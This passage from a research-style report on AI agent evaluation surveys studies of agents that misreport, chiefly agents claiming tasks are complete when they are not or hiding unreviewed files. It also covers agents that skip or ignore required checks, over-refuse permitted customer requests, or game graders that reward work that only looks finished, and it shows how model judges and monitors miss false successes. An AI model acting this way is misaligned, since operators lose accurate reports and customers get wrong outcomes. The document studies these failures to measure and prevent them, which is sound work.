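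When Vasudevan and colleagues turned down the reasoning setting, completion fell by about 13 percentage points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 8.5 for Muse Spark 1.2. Obstacles in the cases were not the main cause of early stopping. When the researchers removed delays, deadlines and misleading contacts, Muse Spark completed only two points more of its runs and Gemini eight points fewer.

Some early stops have more to do with the length of the conversation than with the task. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work too soon as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window, which developers call "context anxiety". Summarising the older messages didn't solve the problem, so Anthropic's harness cleared the context and restarted the model with notes on the state of the work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't stop early in this way and no longer needed the resets.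 These are engineers' observations from building harnesses, not controlled measurements, but they show that a workaround for one model can become unnecessary with the next.

Training may also encourage agents to stop early. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite controlled studies in which models trained on short interactions stopped early even when they could have continued. They also suggest, but didn't test, that rewarding work that looks finished encourages agents to stop early, since claiming to have done a tedious step takes much less effort than doing it.

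### Carrying on too long

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and continue when further steps would achieve nothing. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents stop using a search tool once they have judged its results useless.

The agents had to answer questions that require two linked facts. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts, and the agent could take up to eight actions to search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its answer. To simulate a failure, the software replaced a result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. Across six conditions, the tool always worked, always failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. An agent would therefore do badly if it always stopped at the first bad result or never stopped early.

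After each result, Zhang and colleagues asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this question, so the question couldn't affect the run. The models called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 percent of questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292.

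Claude Haiku 4.5 would have done better to stop searching. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 of 284 questions right, using what it remembered from training. When it wasn't made to answer, it answered only one of them. In one run it called every result irrelevant and recalled a key fact at the sixth step, but kept searching until it ran out of actions.

A wrong belief about the value of searching doesn't fully explain this. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chances if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B estimated that it had a better chance if it answered immediately, but it did so at only 32 of them.

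### Measuring what a stop responds to

A success rate can't reveal why an agent stopped. An agent that always answers at the last possible moment may do as well as one that gives up on a broken tool. Zhang and colleagues separated them by comparing runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | all results so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful).

Suppose that after four results, an agent stops and answers in 40 percent of the runs where every result was useless and in 10 percent of the runs where at least one was useful. Then Δ, the difference between the two rates, is 0.30, and useless results make the agent more likely to stop. An agent that always stops at the same step has a Δ of zero.

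A negative Δ isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately estimated how each further useless result changed the chance of answering. For the three smallest models, the chance fell by 1 to 2 percentage points per result, so useless results didn't make them stop.

They then tried several ways to correct this. The table shows Δ and the success rate for two of the models, averaged over the six conditions.

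| Change | Qwen3-8B: Δ | Success | Llama-3.1-8B: Δ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.448 | −0.02 | 0.263 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 0.423 | −0.19 | 0.269 |
| Stated budget with a counter | −0.20 | 0.464 | −0.10 | 0.312 |
| Instruction to answer after five useless results | −0.18 | 0.439 | +0.09 | 0.267 |
| Stated budget and a price for each call | −0.19 | 0.458 | −0.17 | 0.317 |
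| Running count of useless results | −0.15 | 0.426 | −0.14 | 0.266 |
| Harness enforces the answer after five | +0.33 | 0.474 | +0.37 | 0.328 |
| Stated budget and enforced answer | +0.20 | 0.478 | +0.27 | 0.337 |

Qwen3-8B had been carrying on too long, but allowing it to answer from memory made it stop too early. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55 percent of the time.

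Stating the budget raised success, but it mostly led the smaller models to answer at the deadline. When a tool was failing, they gave 51 to 79 percent of their answers with the last action. When the budget doubled to 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth to answer and made about twice as many calls, with no gain in success. Even a running count didn't get them to stop based on the evidence, so losing count can't be the whole explanation.

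Newer and larger models did only somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one whose decisions to stop depended partly on the evidence without the enforced rule. It still used up its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B mostly kept searching. With extended reasoning, it answered from memory on 97 percent of questions when the tool never worked, but it also answered before getting any real result on 47 percent of questions when the tool recovered after two failures.

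### The enforced answer step

Only one change worked for every model. After the agent had judged five consecutive results useless, the harness removed every option except giving an answer. A useful result reset the count.

This rule guarantees a positive Δ, so a positive Δ is not evidence that the rule helps. The success rate is better evidence, and it rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 40 to 51 percent when the tool never worked, but its gain over all six conditions was too small to be statistically significant on 100 questions. Doubling the budget did not change the usual stopping point.

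Part of the benefit comes from making the agent answer at some point. A harness that marked results as useless at random, but as often as the real rule did, came within 1.1 to 2.9 points of that rule. A simple program that marked a result as useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well, so the agent's own judgement isn't essential.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the main tests on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, and the findings were similar. When the agents received misleading results on the right topic, which are harder to recognise, their judgements were less accurate, but most still kept searching. The threshold of five suits a tool that either recovers within three failures or never recovers. If a tool takes longer to recover, the agent could be forced to give up just before the tool works again.

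The rule would also need a different ending in a fixed workflow. Zhang and colleagues let the agent answer from memory, which makes sense for a quiz question. If `validate_refund` keeps returning nothing useful, the refund agent can't supply the approved figure from memory. The harness should end the attempts and allow the agent only to report that the refund hasn't been validated or paid.

### Reports that hide an early stop

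An agent that stops after calculating the refund can tell the customer that it comes to $54 but that nobody has paid it yet. It can also give only the amount and let her assume that the money is on its way. Or it can say that it has paid her, which is a false success, a report that the task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026), Advani measured how often failed runs end this way, using 9,876 published runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "I'm unable". A human check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5 percent of the time.

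| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Telecom customers can see for themselves whether the phone works, which may discourage false reports. But Advani studied only one such domain, and it differs from the others in many ways. The rate of false reports also varied widely by model, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen tended to reason that the action must have worked rather than check whether it had.

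False successes include cases other than early stops, such as an agent changing the wrong reservation and reporting success. "Honest failure" includes messages such as "shall I proceed?", which might be a needless question or a confirmation that the policy requires.

The link to early stopping is clearer in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated shopping, payment and music apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so Advani didn't have to interpret its wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. A long series of calls that only read data, followed directly by the claim of completion, was among the strongest signs of a false success. For example, an agent might look through a user's payments several times without ever making one.

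The 75.8 percent figure comes from tests of GPT-4o and three other models that are long superseded, in two agent designs. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs that recorded no status because the agent had stopped mid-task, so the figure omits the most obvious early stops.

### Why model judges miss false success

Operators often have a second language model read each trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of τ²-bench runs. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1.

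No judge scored above 0.64. Telling the judges to use a checklist or examine the run turn by turn didn't help, nor did showing them the full task specification. They seem to have relied on the agent's confident closing message. They were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success.

On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the calls, the best judge scored 0.54 at telling false successes from honest failures. A much simpler program, trained on labelled runs to recognise typical words or calls, scored about 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld when tested on new tasks. If staff reviewed the tenth of τ²-bench runs that the program rated most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge's ratings. Half of the program's alarms would be false, and it needs new examples for each domain.

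All five judges are now old, so current models may do better. Their performance may also depend on how they were used. In the overclaiming study, Smyth and colleagues also used a model as a judge, but software first used the trace to list the files the agent had never opened. The judge only had to compare this list with the agent's report. Similarly, the shop could check the trace for a successful `issue_refund` call before reading what the agent told the customer.

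### Claims of a complete review

In their September 2026 study, Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five jobs that required reading a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. The files all fitted into the models' context windows, the tools all worked, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

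Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68 percent). These runs meet the definition of a premature stop, since the agent could have opened the remaining files. In 53 percent of them, the agent falsely reported a complete review. In 27 percent it didn't mention the unread files, and in 20 percent it acknowledged them.

The models differed mainly in how their output misled readers. Claude Opus 5 left files unread in 61 runs. Its output disclosed this in 25 of them and falsely described the review as complete in the other 36. Grok-4.6's output made false claims in only 8 of 82 incomplete runs, but didn't mention the unread files in 54. GPT-5.6 Luna's output disclosed them in only 3 of 78 incomplete runs. A score that counted only explicit false claims would greatly understate how often Grok-4.6's output misled readers.

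Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that opened every file missed 32 percent of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed to have opened them all missed 58 percent.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, telling them to delegate parts of the review to other agents made the reviews more complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the report hid the gap in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

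These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents in general. An agent processing a four-call refund has much less to leave out. Smyth and colleagues developed the review jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus on them, and found that smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Honest partial reports

Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77 percent of the planted defects, more than any other group, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files. Honesty and completion therefore need separate scores, because a combined score would rank these agents last even though their reports were the most accurate.

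Agents that report partial work tend to be right. In DeployBench, 33 agents stopped and reported a partial setup, and 32 of those setups failed the hidden test. Reports of success were much less reliable, and were right at most 55 percent of the time. At least 60 failed runs had reported success, and of the 74 runs in the study that passed, one had reported a partial setup.

The newer models in BABA-Bench did better, but not well enough to rely on. Reviewers found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed a completed case, and 32 percent of those came from incomplete runs. Claude Opus 5's claims were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A third of all final summaries mixed finished and open work, which Vasudevan and colleagues didn't count as claims of completion. It is difficult to decide what a summary claims, and the first two reviewers agreed only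 moderately.

Training can reward honest reports directly. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still hid the missing work in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. One possible reason is that the reviews were possible but tedious, so an honest report would have had to disclose unfinished work rather than an impossible task.

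## Skipping required validation steps

An agent can finish a task but skip the validation step that would have caught its mistake. If it pays a refund without calling `validate_refund`, the customer still gets the money and the final report looks normal, so the task appears complete.

A validation step can fail in three ways. In a skipped check, the agent never makes the required call. In a late check, it makes the call only after the action the check should have controlled. In an ignored check, it makes the call in time but then acts against the result.

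### Skipped, late and ignored checks

Checks before an action establish whether the agent may take it, for example by confirming the customer's identity and the amount, while later checks establish whether the action took effect. `validate_refund` belongs before the payment. Suppose the shop also adds `refund_status`, a read-only tool that the agent must call after paying and before reporting to the customer. Both checks can fail in all three ways on the order where the calculator misses the discount and returns $60 instead of $54.

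| Failure | Before paying: `validate_refund` | After paying: `refund_status` |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | The agent pays $60 without validating | The agent tells the customer she has her money without looking |
| Late | It pays $60, then validates and learns that the figure is $54 | It tells the customer, then looks and finds no payment |
| Ignored | It validates, receives $54 and pays $60 anyway | It looks, finds no payment and tells the customer she has her money |

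A missed check before an action is usually harder to repair than a missed check after one. If the agent skips the status check after a payment, a member of staff can run it an hour later and still fix the problem. If validation runs late, the shop only learns how much money it has to recover, and a late identity check can't undo the disclosure of somebody's address. A status check can also run too early, while the payment is still in progress.

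Rules about which calls an agent makes and in what order, such as AgentLTL's, catch checks that are skipped or made too late. To find a check that the agent ignored, software has to compare the check's result with what the agent did next. For example, an agent follows the rule "validate before paying" even though it pays $60 after the validation step returns $54. An outcome score would catch that overpayment.

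A check can also cover the wrong thing. Suppose the agent validates $54 for the lamp, the customer adds a $20 shade to the return, and the agent pays $74 without validating again. The trace contains a validation before the payment, but the agent never validated the $74, so the shop should treat this as a skipped check. A check also does little good if it is too weak to catch errors, like the tests that agents in DeployBench chose for themselves.

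### SOPBench

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around checks that must come before an action. It has more than 900 tasks in seven settings: a bank, a motor vehicle department, a healthcare provider, a hotel, a library, a university and an online market. The agent receives the rules in ordinary language. *SOPBench* is separate from the Amazon benchmark of nearly the same name by Nandi and colleagues.

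The benchmark's first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), introduced the method. Each task has one action that would fulfil the customer's request, such as scheduling a driving test. The action has conditions, such as that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test, and one or more tools can verify each condition. Some of those tools have conditions of their own. Software turns these dependencies into a directed graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose edges show which checks must come before which calls. For the refund workflow, the graph would be a single line from `lookup_order` through `calculate_refund` and `validate_refund` to `issue_refund`.

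The conditions an agent must verify can combine in several ways. With "and", all of them must hold. With "or", one is enough. For example, the motor vehicle department accepts either a password or a social security number as identification. In a chain, the agent must verify the conditions in a fixed order. A graph can represent the alternatives that "or" allows, which a single reference trace cannot.

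A run must pass three tests. First, the agent must not take any action whose conditions don't hold, which is checked by a program that implements the same rules. Second, the final database must match the one the program produces. Third, the agent's calls must satisfy the graph, because agents can guess. If an agent schedules a driving test for an eligible customer without checking anything, the database may still be right, but the graph shows that the agent skipped the checks. The program catches agents that ignore what a check finds, for example by scheduling a test for a customer whose record shows that he is 15.

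Li and colleagues generated tasks by varying which conditions were true. When an action requires all three of its conditions to be true, only one of the eight combinations permits it, so the agent should refuse in many tasks.

GPT-4o passed 69 percent of AgentOrca's 663 tasks, which span five domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 percent, and five other models passed between 31 and 44 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 72 percent of bank tasks but only 33 percent of library tasks, although library actions had the fewest conditions on average, so the number of conditions doesn't explain the failures by itself. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which ran only on the healthcare tasks, passed 92 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's rate fell to 25 percent when customers tried to talk the agent out of the rules.

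The current version dates from June 2025 and covers 18 models. The reasoning model o4-mini-high did especially well, but Li and colleagues report pass rates of 30 to 50 percent for other powerful models. An agent also fails if it runs every check and then wrongly refuses, so these rates don't measure skipped checks alone.

### Later scores

More recently, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran six models on SOPBench's bank tasks for *Compile, Then Page*. They first removed nine tasks that no earlier run had passed. These tasks came from three types of request, and the researchers traced the failures in two of those types to faults in the simulated bank. Of the remaining 125 tasks, 39 call for an action and 86 for a refusal.

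They also rewrote the rules as a program in the prompt, with each check next to the tool that performs it and an explicit refusal if the check fails. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

| Model | Original rules | Rules rewritten as a program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 |
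| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 |

The best official 2025 result on the same 125 tasks was 82.4 percent, so the newer models had made little progress with the original rules. But the comparison is loose because scores depend heavily on the harness. Qwen2.5-7B passed 5.2 percent of the full set of bank tasks on the official leaderboard and 65.6 percent of this slightly smaller set in the harness that Yu and colleagues used, with the same rules in the prompt.

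DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained because it refused correctly more often. Its score on tasks that called for a refusal rose from 69 to 93 percent, while its score on the other tasks fell from 74 to 72 percent. Adding instructions for each check to the original rules, without reorganising them, raised its overall score only to 76.8 percent. Agents may therefore miss checks partly because rules written in ordinary prose make it hard to see which call checks which condition, and what to do if the condition isn't met.

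An agent can also fail a run by making too many checks. In another test, software showed the agent one part of the procedure at a time, and GPT-4o-mini kept checking after it had completed the action. In 19 of its 64 failures, the final state was correct and only the sequence of calls was wrong.

Stating a procedure in the prompt can also make an agent refuse customers it should help. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the procedure on 40 tasks from each of SOPBench's seven domains. Adding the procedure raised the share of forbidden requests the agent blocked from 32 to 94 percent, but lowered the share of permitted requests it completed from 91 to 64 percent. In the hotel domain, completions fell from 100 to 30 percent. On tasks with at least ten conditions, the agent completed 18 percent of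 permitted requests when given the procedure.

Neither of these percentages shows whether the agent ran the checks. An agent that refused every customer without looking anything up would block 100 percent of the forbidden requests.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

τ-bench scores only outcomes, so a successful run may contain skipped, late or ignored checks. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for these with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task. A model judge then read the whole conversation, including the tool results, and applied four integrity tests.

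| Test | What it compares | A failure in the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | the agent's actions and the policy | It pays without validating |
| Policy faithfulness | what it says about the policy and the policy itself | It tells the customer that discounted lamps are never refundable, though no rule says so |
| Execution consistency | what it says it did and what it did | It says it has paid but never called `issue_refund` |
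| Data faithfulness | the data it reports and the tool results | It reports $60 when the validator returned $54 |

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right final state but contains a violation. Their gate rejects all such runs:

gated success = success × the four integrity tests × intent × questions,

where every factor is 0 or 1. "Intent" means that the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and "questions" means that it answered everything she asked or explained why it couldn't. A single failure on any of the six tests makes the product zero.

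| Model | Retail success, before and after the gate | Airline success, before and after | All four retail runs succeed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.44 | 0.58, 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61, 0.27 | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.31, 0.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68, 0.16 | 0.40, 0.09 | 0.46, 0.03 |

In retail, the gate removed about 27 percent of GPT-5's successes, 56 percent of Kimi's and 76 percent of Mistral's. Mistral ranked above Kimi on the ordinary success rate but below it after the gate, so a shop choosing between the two on the ordinary rate would have picked Mistral, which had more hidden violations.

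Skipped checks were a minority of these violations. The judge's categories include a "missing required check", but the published breakdown counts it under policy compliance, together with forbidden actions and forbidden decisions. In the airline domain, policy compliance failures made up 35 percent of the errors in GPT-5's corrupt successes, 30 percent in Kimi's and 24 percent in Mistral's. False statements about the policy or the data made up 35, 65 and 55 percent, respectively. For example, Mistral gave one customer a total of $282 when the tool results added up to $542. Execution consistency failures, in which the agent claims an action it never took, can be both skipped steps and misstatements.

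In one run, Kimi skipped a required confirmation and misstated a flight time. A customer wanted to move a flight to the next day and have the refund go to a travel certificate. The agent told him that one of the new flights left at 5 pm, although the tool had returned 11 pm. The certificate could not be used for the refund, so the agent sent the $2,580 to his gift card without asking him, which violated a policy requiring confirmation. The run received full marks because the database ended up with the right flights and the right card.

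In another run, GPT-5 ignored the result of a check. A customer complaining about a delay falsely claimed to be a Gold member, and the agent offered her a $50 certificate on that basis before looking her up. It then retrieved her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but still called her a Gold member in its summary when it passed the case to a member of staff. This run also received full marks because nothing in the database had changed.

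### How far to trust the judge

The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues checked its judgments in three ways. For two types of error that involve an unneeded or forbidden call, software compared the agent's calls with the list the task required. The software found an extra call in 60 of 67 cases of one type and 155 of 171 cases of the other. For the remaining types, people reviewed a random sample of 150 assessments and confirmed 134. Cao and colleagues also read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 124.

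These figures show that the judge was usually right when it reported a violation, but they don't measure how many violations it missed, so the true gated scores could be lower. The software comparison is also weak evidence, since an extra call isn't necessarily forbidden.

The benchmark itself caused some violations. In one GPT-5 run, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, before the agent could book. The judge recorded a failure to carry out a promised action. If the agent had made the booking, τ-bench would have marked the run as failed, because its expected database contained no new reservation. Four of Mistral's 14 execution-consistency failures also came from the way the simulation ended.

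The gate disqualifies a success for any violation, whether an unanswered question or an unauthorised payment. The fall from 0.79 to 0.58 therefore measures how often GPT-5's successes were flawed, but not how often those flaws were dangerous.

### What AgentPex counted

AgentPex has the same problem with severity. Sharma and colleagues used this tool to find violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had perfect scores. The types of violation differed sharply among the three models, all of which are now old.

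| Violation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for the customer alongside a tool call | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Several tool calls in one turn | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| No second look after a change | 30 | fewer | fewer |
| No authentication before changing an account | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Arithmetic without the required calculator | 11 | not given | not given |

Only the last three rows concern missing steps, and they differ in importance. Skipping authentication could let a stranger change a customer's account. In the printed example of missing arithmetic, the agent correctly wrote that $248 and $259 make $507. Some of the missing second checks may have been part of a model's predicted plan but not required by the written policy.

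Xiao and colleagues re-scored published τ²-bench traces with 37 fixed rules that software can check from the tool names, arguments and order of calls. The newer Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four runs on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it succeeded four times without a violation. The main cause is probably that the model wrote text alongside a tool call, which was the most common violation in the Claude runs and occurred in 97 to 99 percent of Claude 3.7's successful runs. If 3 percent of successful runs avoid this breach and runs are independent, fewer than one in a million sets of four successes would be free of violations, even if the agent broke no other rule. The absence of tasks with four clean successes is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent takes dangerous shortcuts.

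A combined score can hide the violations that matter most. On AgentPex's measure of whether agents followed rules about the order of steps, o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.2, yet o4-mini was the only one of the three models that skipped authentication. Sharma and colleagues also warn that AgentPex can penalise one mistake twice, because a rule such as "don't write to the customer while calling a tool" may appear in two of its lists.

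### Whether skipping a redundant check is a fault

If a run ends correctly, the skipped check would have changed nothing, and the agent has saved time and money. Capable models seem to check less when a task is easy. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. On the easiest tasks, the three strongest models used 42 percent as many tokens as the other five. Shi and colleagues read some of the traces and found that the weaker models spent part of the extra tokens on redundant verification, while the stronger ones accepted tool outputs and moved on. This supports the view that some checking only makes up for weak reasoning, but those were mostly checks that the models chose to make, not ones that a workflow required.

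The economic case depends on how often the check finds something. Suppose that a call to `validate_refund` costs the shop 2 cents and a wrong payment costs it $6 on average. The check pays for itself if the calculator is wrong on more than

0.02 / 6 = 1/300

of orders. If it is wrong on one order in 1,000, the shop would save money by dropping the validator. If it is wrong on one in 100, each call to the validator saves 6 cents on average and costs 2.

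An agent can't tell during a run which of these situations it is in. Even the shop would need about 900 validations in a row without a disagreement to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1/300. It can collect those records only if its agents keep calling the validator. Those calls would also show when a change to the calculator had introduced a new error.

Kimi's refund to the gift card illustrates the difficulty. Asking the simulated customer would probably have changed nothing, because he was scripted to be content with a refund to the original payment method, which was that card. But the agent couldn't see the script, and he had last told it that he wanted the certificate.

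Sharma and colleagues defend a second look after an action because a tool can fail without returning an error or return out-of-date information. In their example of the two duplicate flights, the second look would have been redundant, but it would have exposed any cancellation that the tool had reported but not made. The argument is weaker where a tool's confirmation is reliable, and it doesn't cover rules such as the ban on writing to the customer during a call.

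Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that skipping steps can weaken accountability, because an organisation may be unable to work out which part of the system caused a failure. Suppose a customer disputes her refund. If the agent validated the amount, the shop can check the trace to see which figure the validator approved and whether the agent paid it. Otherwise, the shop can see only that the agent paid what the calculator returned.

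Gritta and colleagues tested their approach on 20 research questions, scoring three agents against a list of required steps. On a question about the total points scored by certain drivers in a Formula 1 race, GPT-4.1 found the right answer but added up the points itself instead of running code, and its compliance score was 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. As in AgentLTL's results, how well an agent followed the procedure did not determine whether it got the right answer. Gritta and colleagues counted the missing code step against GPT-4.1 because the step was mandatory, without insisting that the sum needed code.

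The rule itself could still be changed. Gritta and colleagues suggest weighting each step by its risk. They would forgive an agent that skips a web search because it already knows the page's address, but perhaps not one that recalls a critical fact from memory instead of opening the page. If all steps had counted equally, GPT-4.1 would have scored 92. The shop could likewise decide from its own records that refunds under $5 need no validation, and write that into the workflow. An agent that then paid a $4 refund without calling the validator would be compliant, and the shop would still have a record of validation for every larger payment.

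## Trusting, overriding and inventing tool outputs

An agent can make every call the workflow requires and still mishandle the results. `validate_refund` may return a correct figure, a wrong one, or nothing usable, such as an empty field. The agent can use the result, override it with its own figure, flag a problem, or invent a result and attribute it to the tool.

### Twelve cases

The customer paid $54 for her lamp, so the correct refund is $54. The workflow requires the agent to report the figure the validator returned, and "breach" in the table means that the agent broke this rule.

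| The validator returns | Agent uses it | Agent overrides it | Agent flags it | Agent invents a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 (right) | correct | error of fact and breach | correct, with a needless delay | error of fact and breach |
| $60 (wrong) | error of fact | breach, even if the agent's figure is right | correct | error of fact and breach |
| an empty field | error of fact and breach, for example "your refund is $0" | breach, even if the agent's figure is right | correct | error of fact and breach |

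To flag a result, the agent states what the validator returned, says what seems wrong, and holds the payment until a staff member has looked at it.

An agent that passes on the validator's $60 follows the workflow but gives the customer a wrong figure, so the shop has to fix the tool. If the agent replaces the $60 with its own $54, the customer gets the right figure, but the agent has broken the workflow. Inventing a result is always a factual error, because the validator didn't return it, even if the amount is right. AgentLTL's grounding check looks for answers given from memory without any retrieval, which differ from overrides because there is no result to replace.

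### A conflict in numbers

Suppose the tool is right 95 percent of the time and the model's own answer is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that two wrong answers never match.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% | 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% |
| Tool wrong | 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% | 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% |

The tool and the model agree only when both are right, so they disagree in 33.5 percent of cases. The tool is right in 85 percent of those disagreements (28.5 / 33.5), the model in 10 percent and neither in 4 percent. An agent that always trusted its own answer would be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if it always trusted the tool.

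Now suppose the validator reads a price list that nobody has updated since a sale, and it is right only 40 percent of the time. The two disagree in 72 percent of cases. The tool is right in 17 percent of these conflicts, the model in 58 percent and neither in 25 percent. In general, if the tool is right with probability a and the model with probability m, the tool is the better bet in a conflict when

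a(1 − m) > m(1 − a),

which simplifies to a > m. The advantage reverses as soon as the tool becomes less accurate than the model.

An agent can't tell from a single conflict whether the tool is good or stale. If agents flag every conflict, the shop can find out, because the share of orders in conflict would jump from about 34 to 72 percent if the tool went stale. Agents that silently replaced the tool's figure would hide that jump and leave the shop with payments that no validator had approved. A fixed workflow therefore usually calls for a flag, even when the agent's own answer has a good chance of being right.

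Flagging conflicts adds work for staff. With the healthy tool, they would review a third of all orders, and the validator would have been right in 85 percent of those. A more accurate model reduces this work. A model that was right 99 percent of the time would disagree with the same tool on about 6 percent of orders, and it would be right in 83 percent of those conflicts. Current models are probably at least that accurate when calculating a 10 percent discount on $60. But the validator may have information the agent lacks, such as an earlier partial refund on the same lamp. The agent's arithmetic would then be correct but leave out that refund.

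The assumption that errors are independent can also fail. If the calculator and the validator use the same outdated price list, both will return the same wrong figure, so no conflict will appear.

### Where conflicts come from

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) lists three causes of conflict between a tool's output and the model's memory. The tool and the model may hold information from different dates. The tool may return something false. Or the agent may misuse the tool by picking the wrong one, passing wrong arguments or misreading the output. In the shop, these could be an expired discount, a bug in the validator and a mistyped order number. The mistyped number needs a different response from the other two, because a new call with the right number would settle the conflict without involving staff.

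Seven models answered exam questions and mathematics problems twice, once from memory alone and once with tools alone. The last three columns below divide each model's conflicts, the cases where its two answers differed, by which answer was right.

| Model | Questions with a conflict | Tool answer right | Memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% | 59% | 19% | 22% |
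| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.9% | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.4% | 7% | 44% | 48% |

The tool did much worse here than in the worked example, and for two of these models memory was the better source. One likely reason is that the "tool" answer includes the model's own mistakes in using the tool. "Neither" is also far above 4 percent, as expected on questions hard enough that both sources are often wrong. All the models are old, but given these results, a team shouldn't assume that the tool is right in most conflicts until it has measured its own.

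Cheng and colleagues then showed each model both its answer from memory and the tool's answer, and asked it to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o chose the memory answer in 42 percent of cases where the tool was right, and the tool's answer in 42 percent of cases where memory was right, which is not much better than chance. A prompt that warned of misinformation reduced its conflict rate only from 14.1 to 13.8 percent, while extra retrieved documents reduced it to 11.5 percent. A lower conflict rate doesn't show that the remaining answers were right, since memory and the tool can agree on a wrong answer.

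### Overriding a correct result

On mathematics problems, some models rely too much on their own reasoning and override correct tool outputs. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, April 2026) examined open-weight models trained to write and run Python code while reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find a², where a is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The squared distance is x² + (½x² − 9)², which has its minimum of 17 at x² = 16. The model's code returned 17, but its written reasoning had reached 18, and it answered 18.

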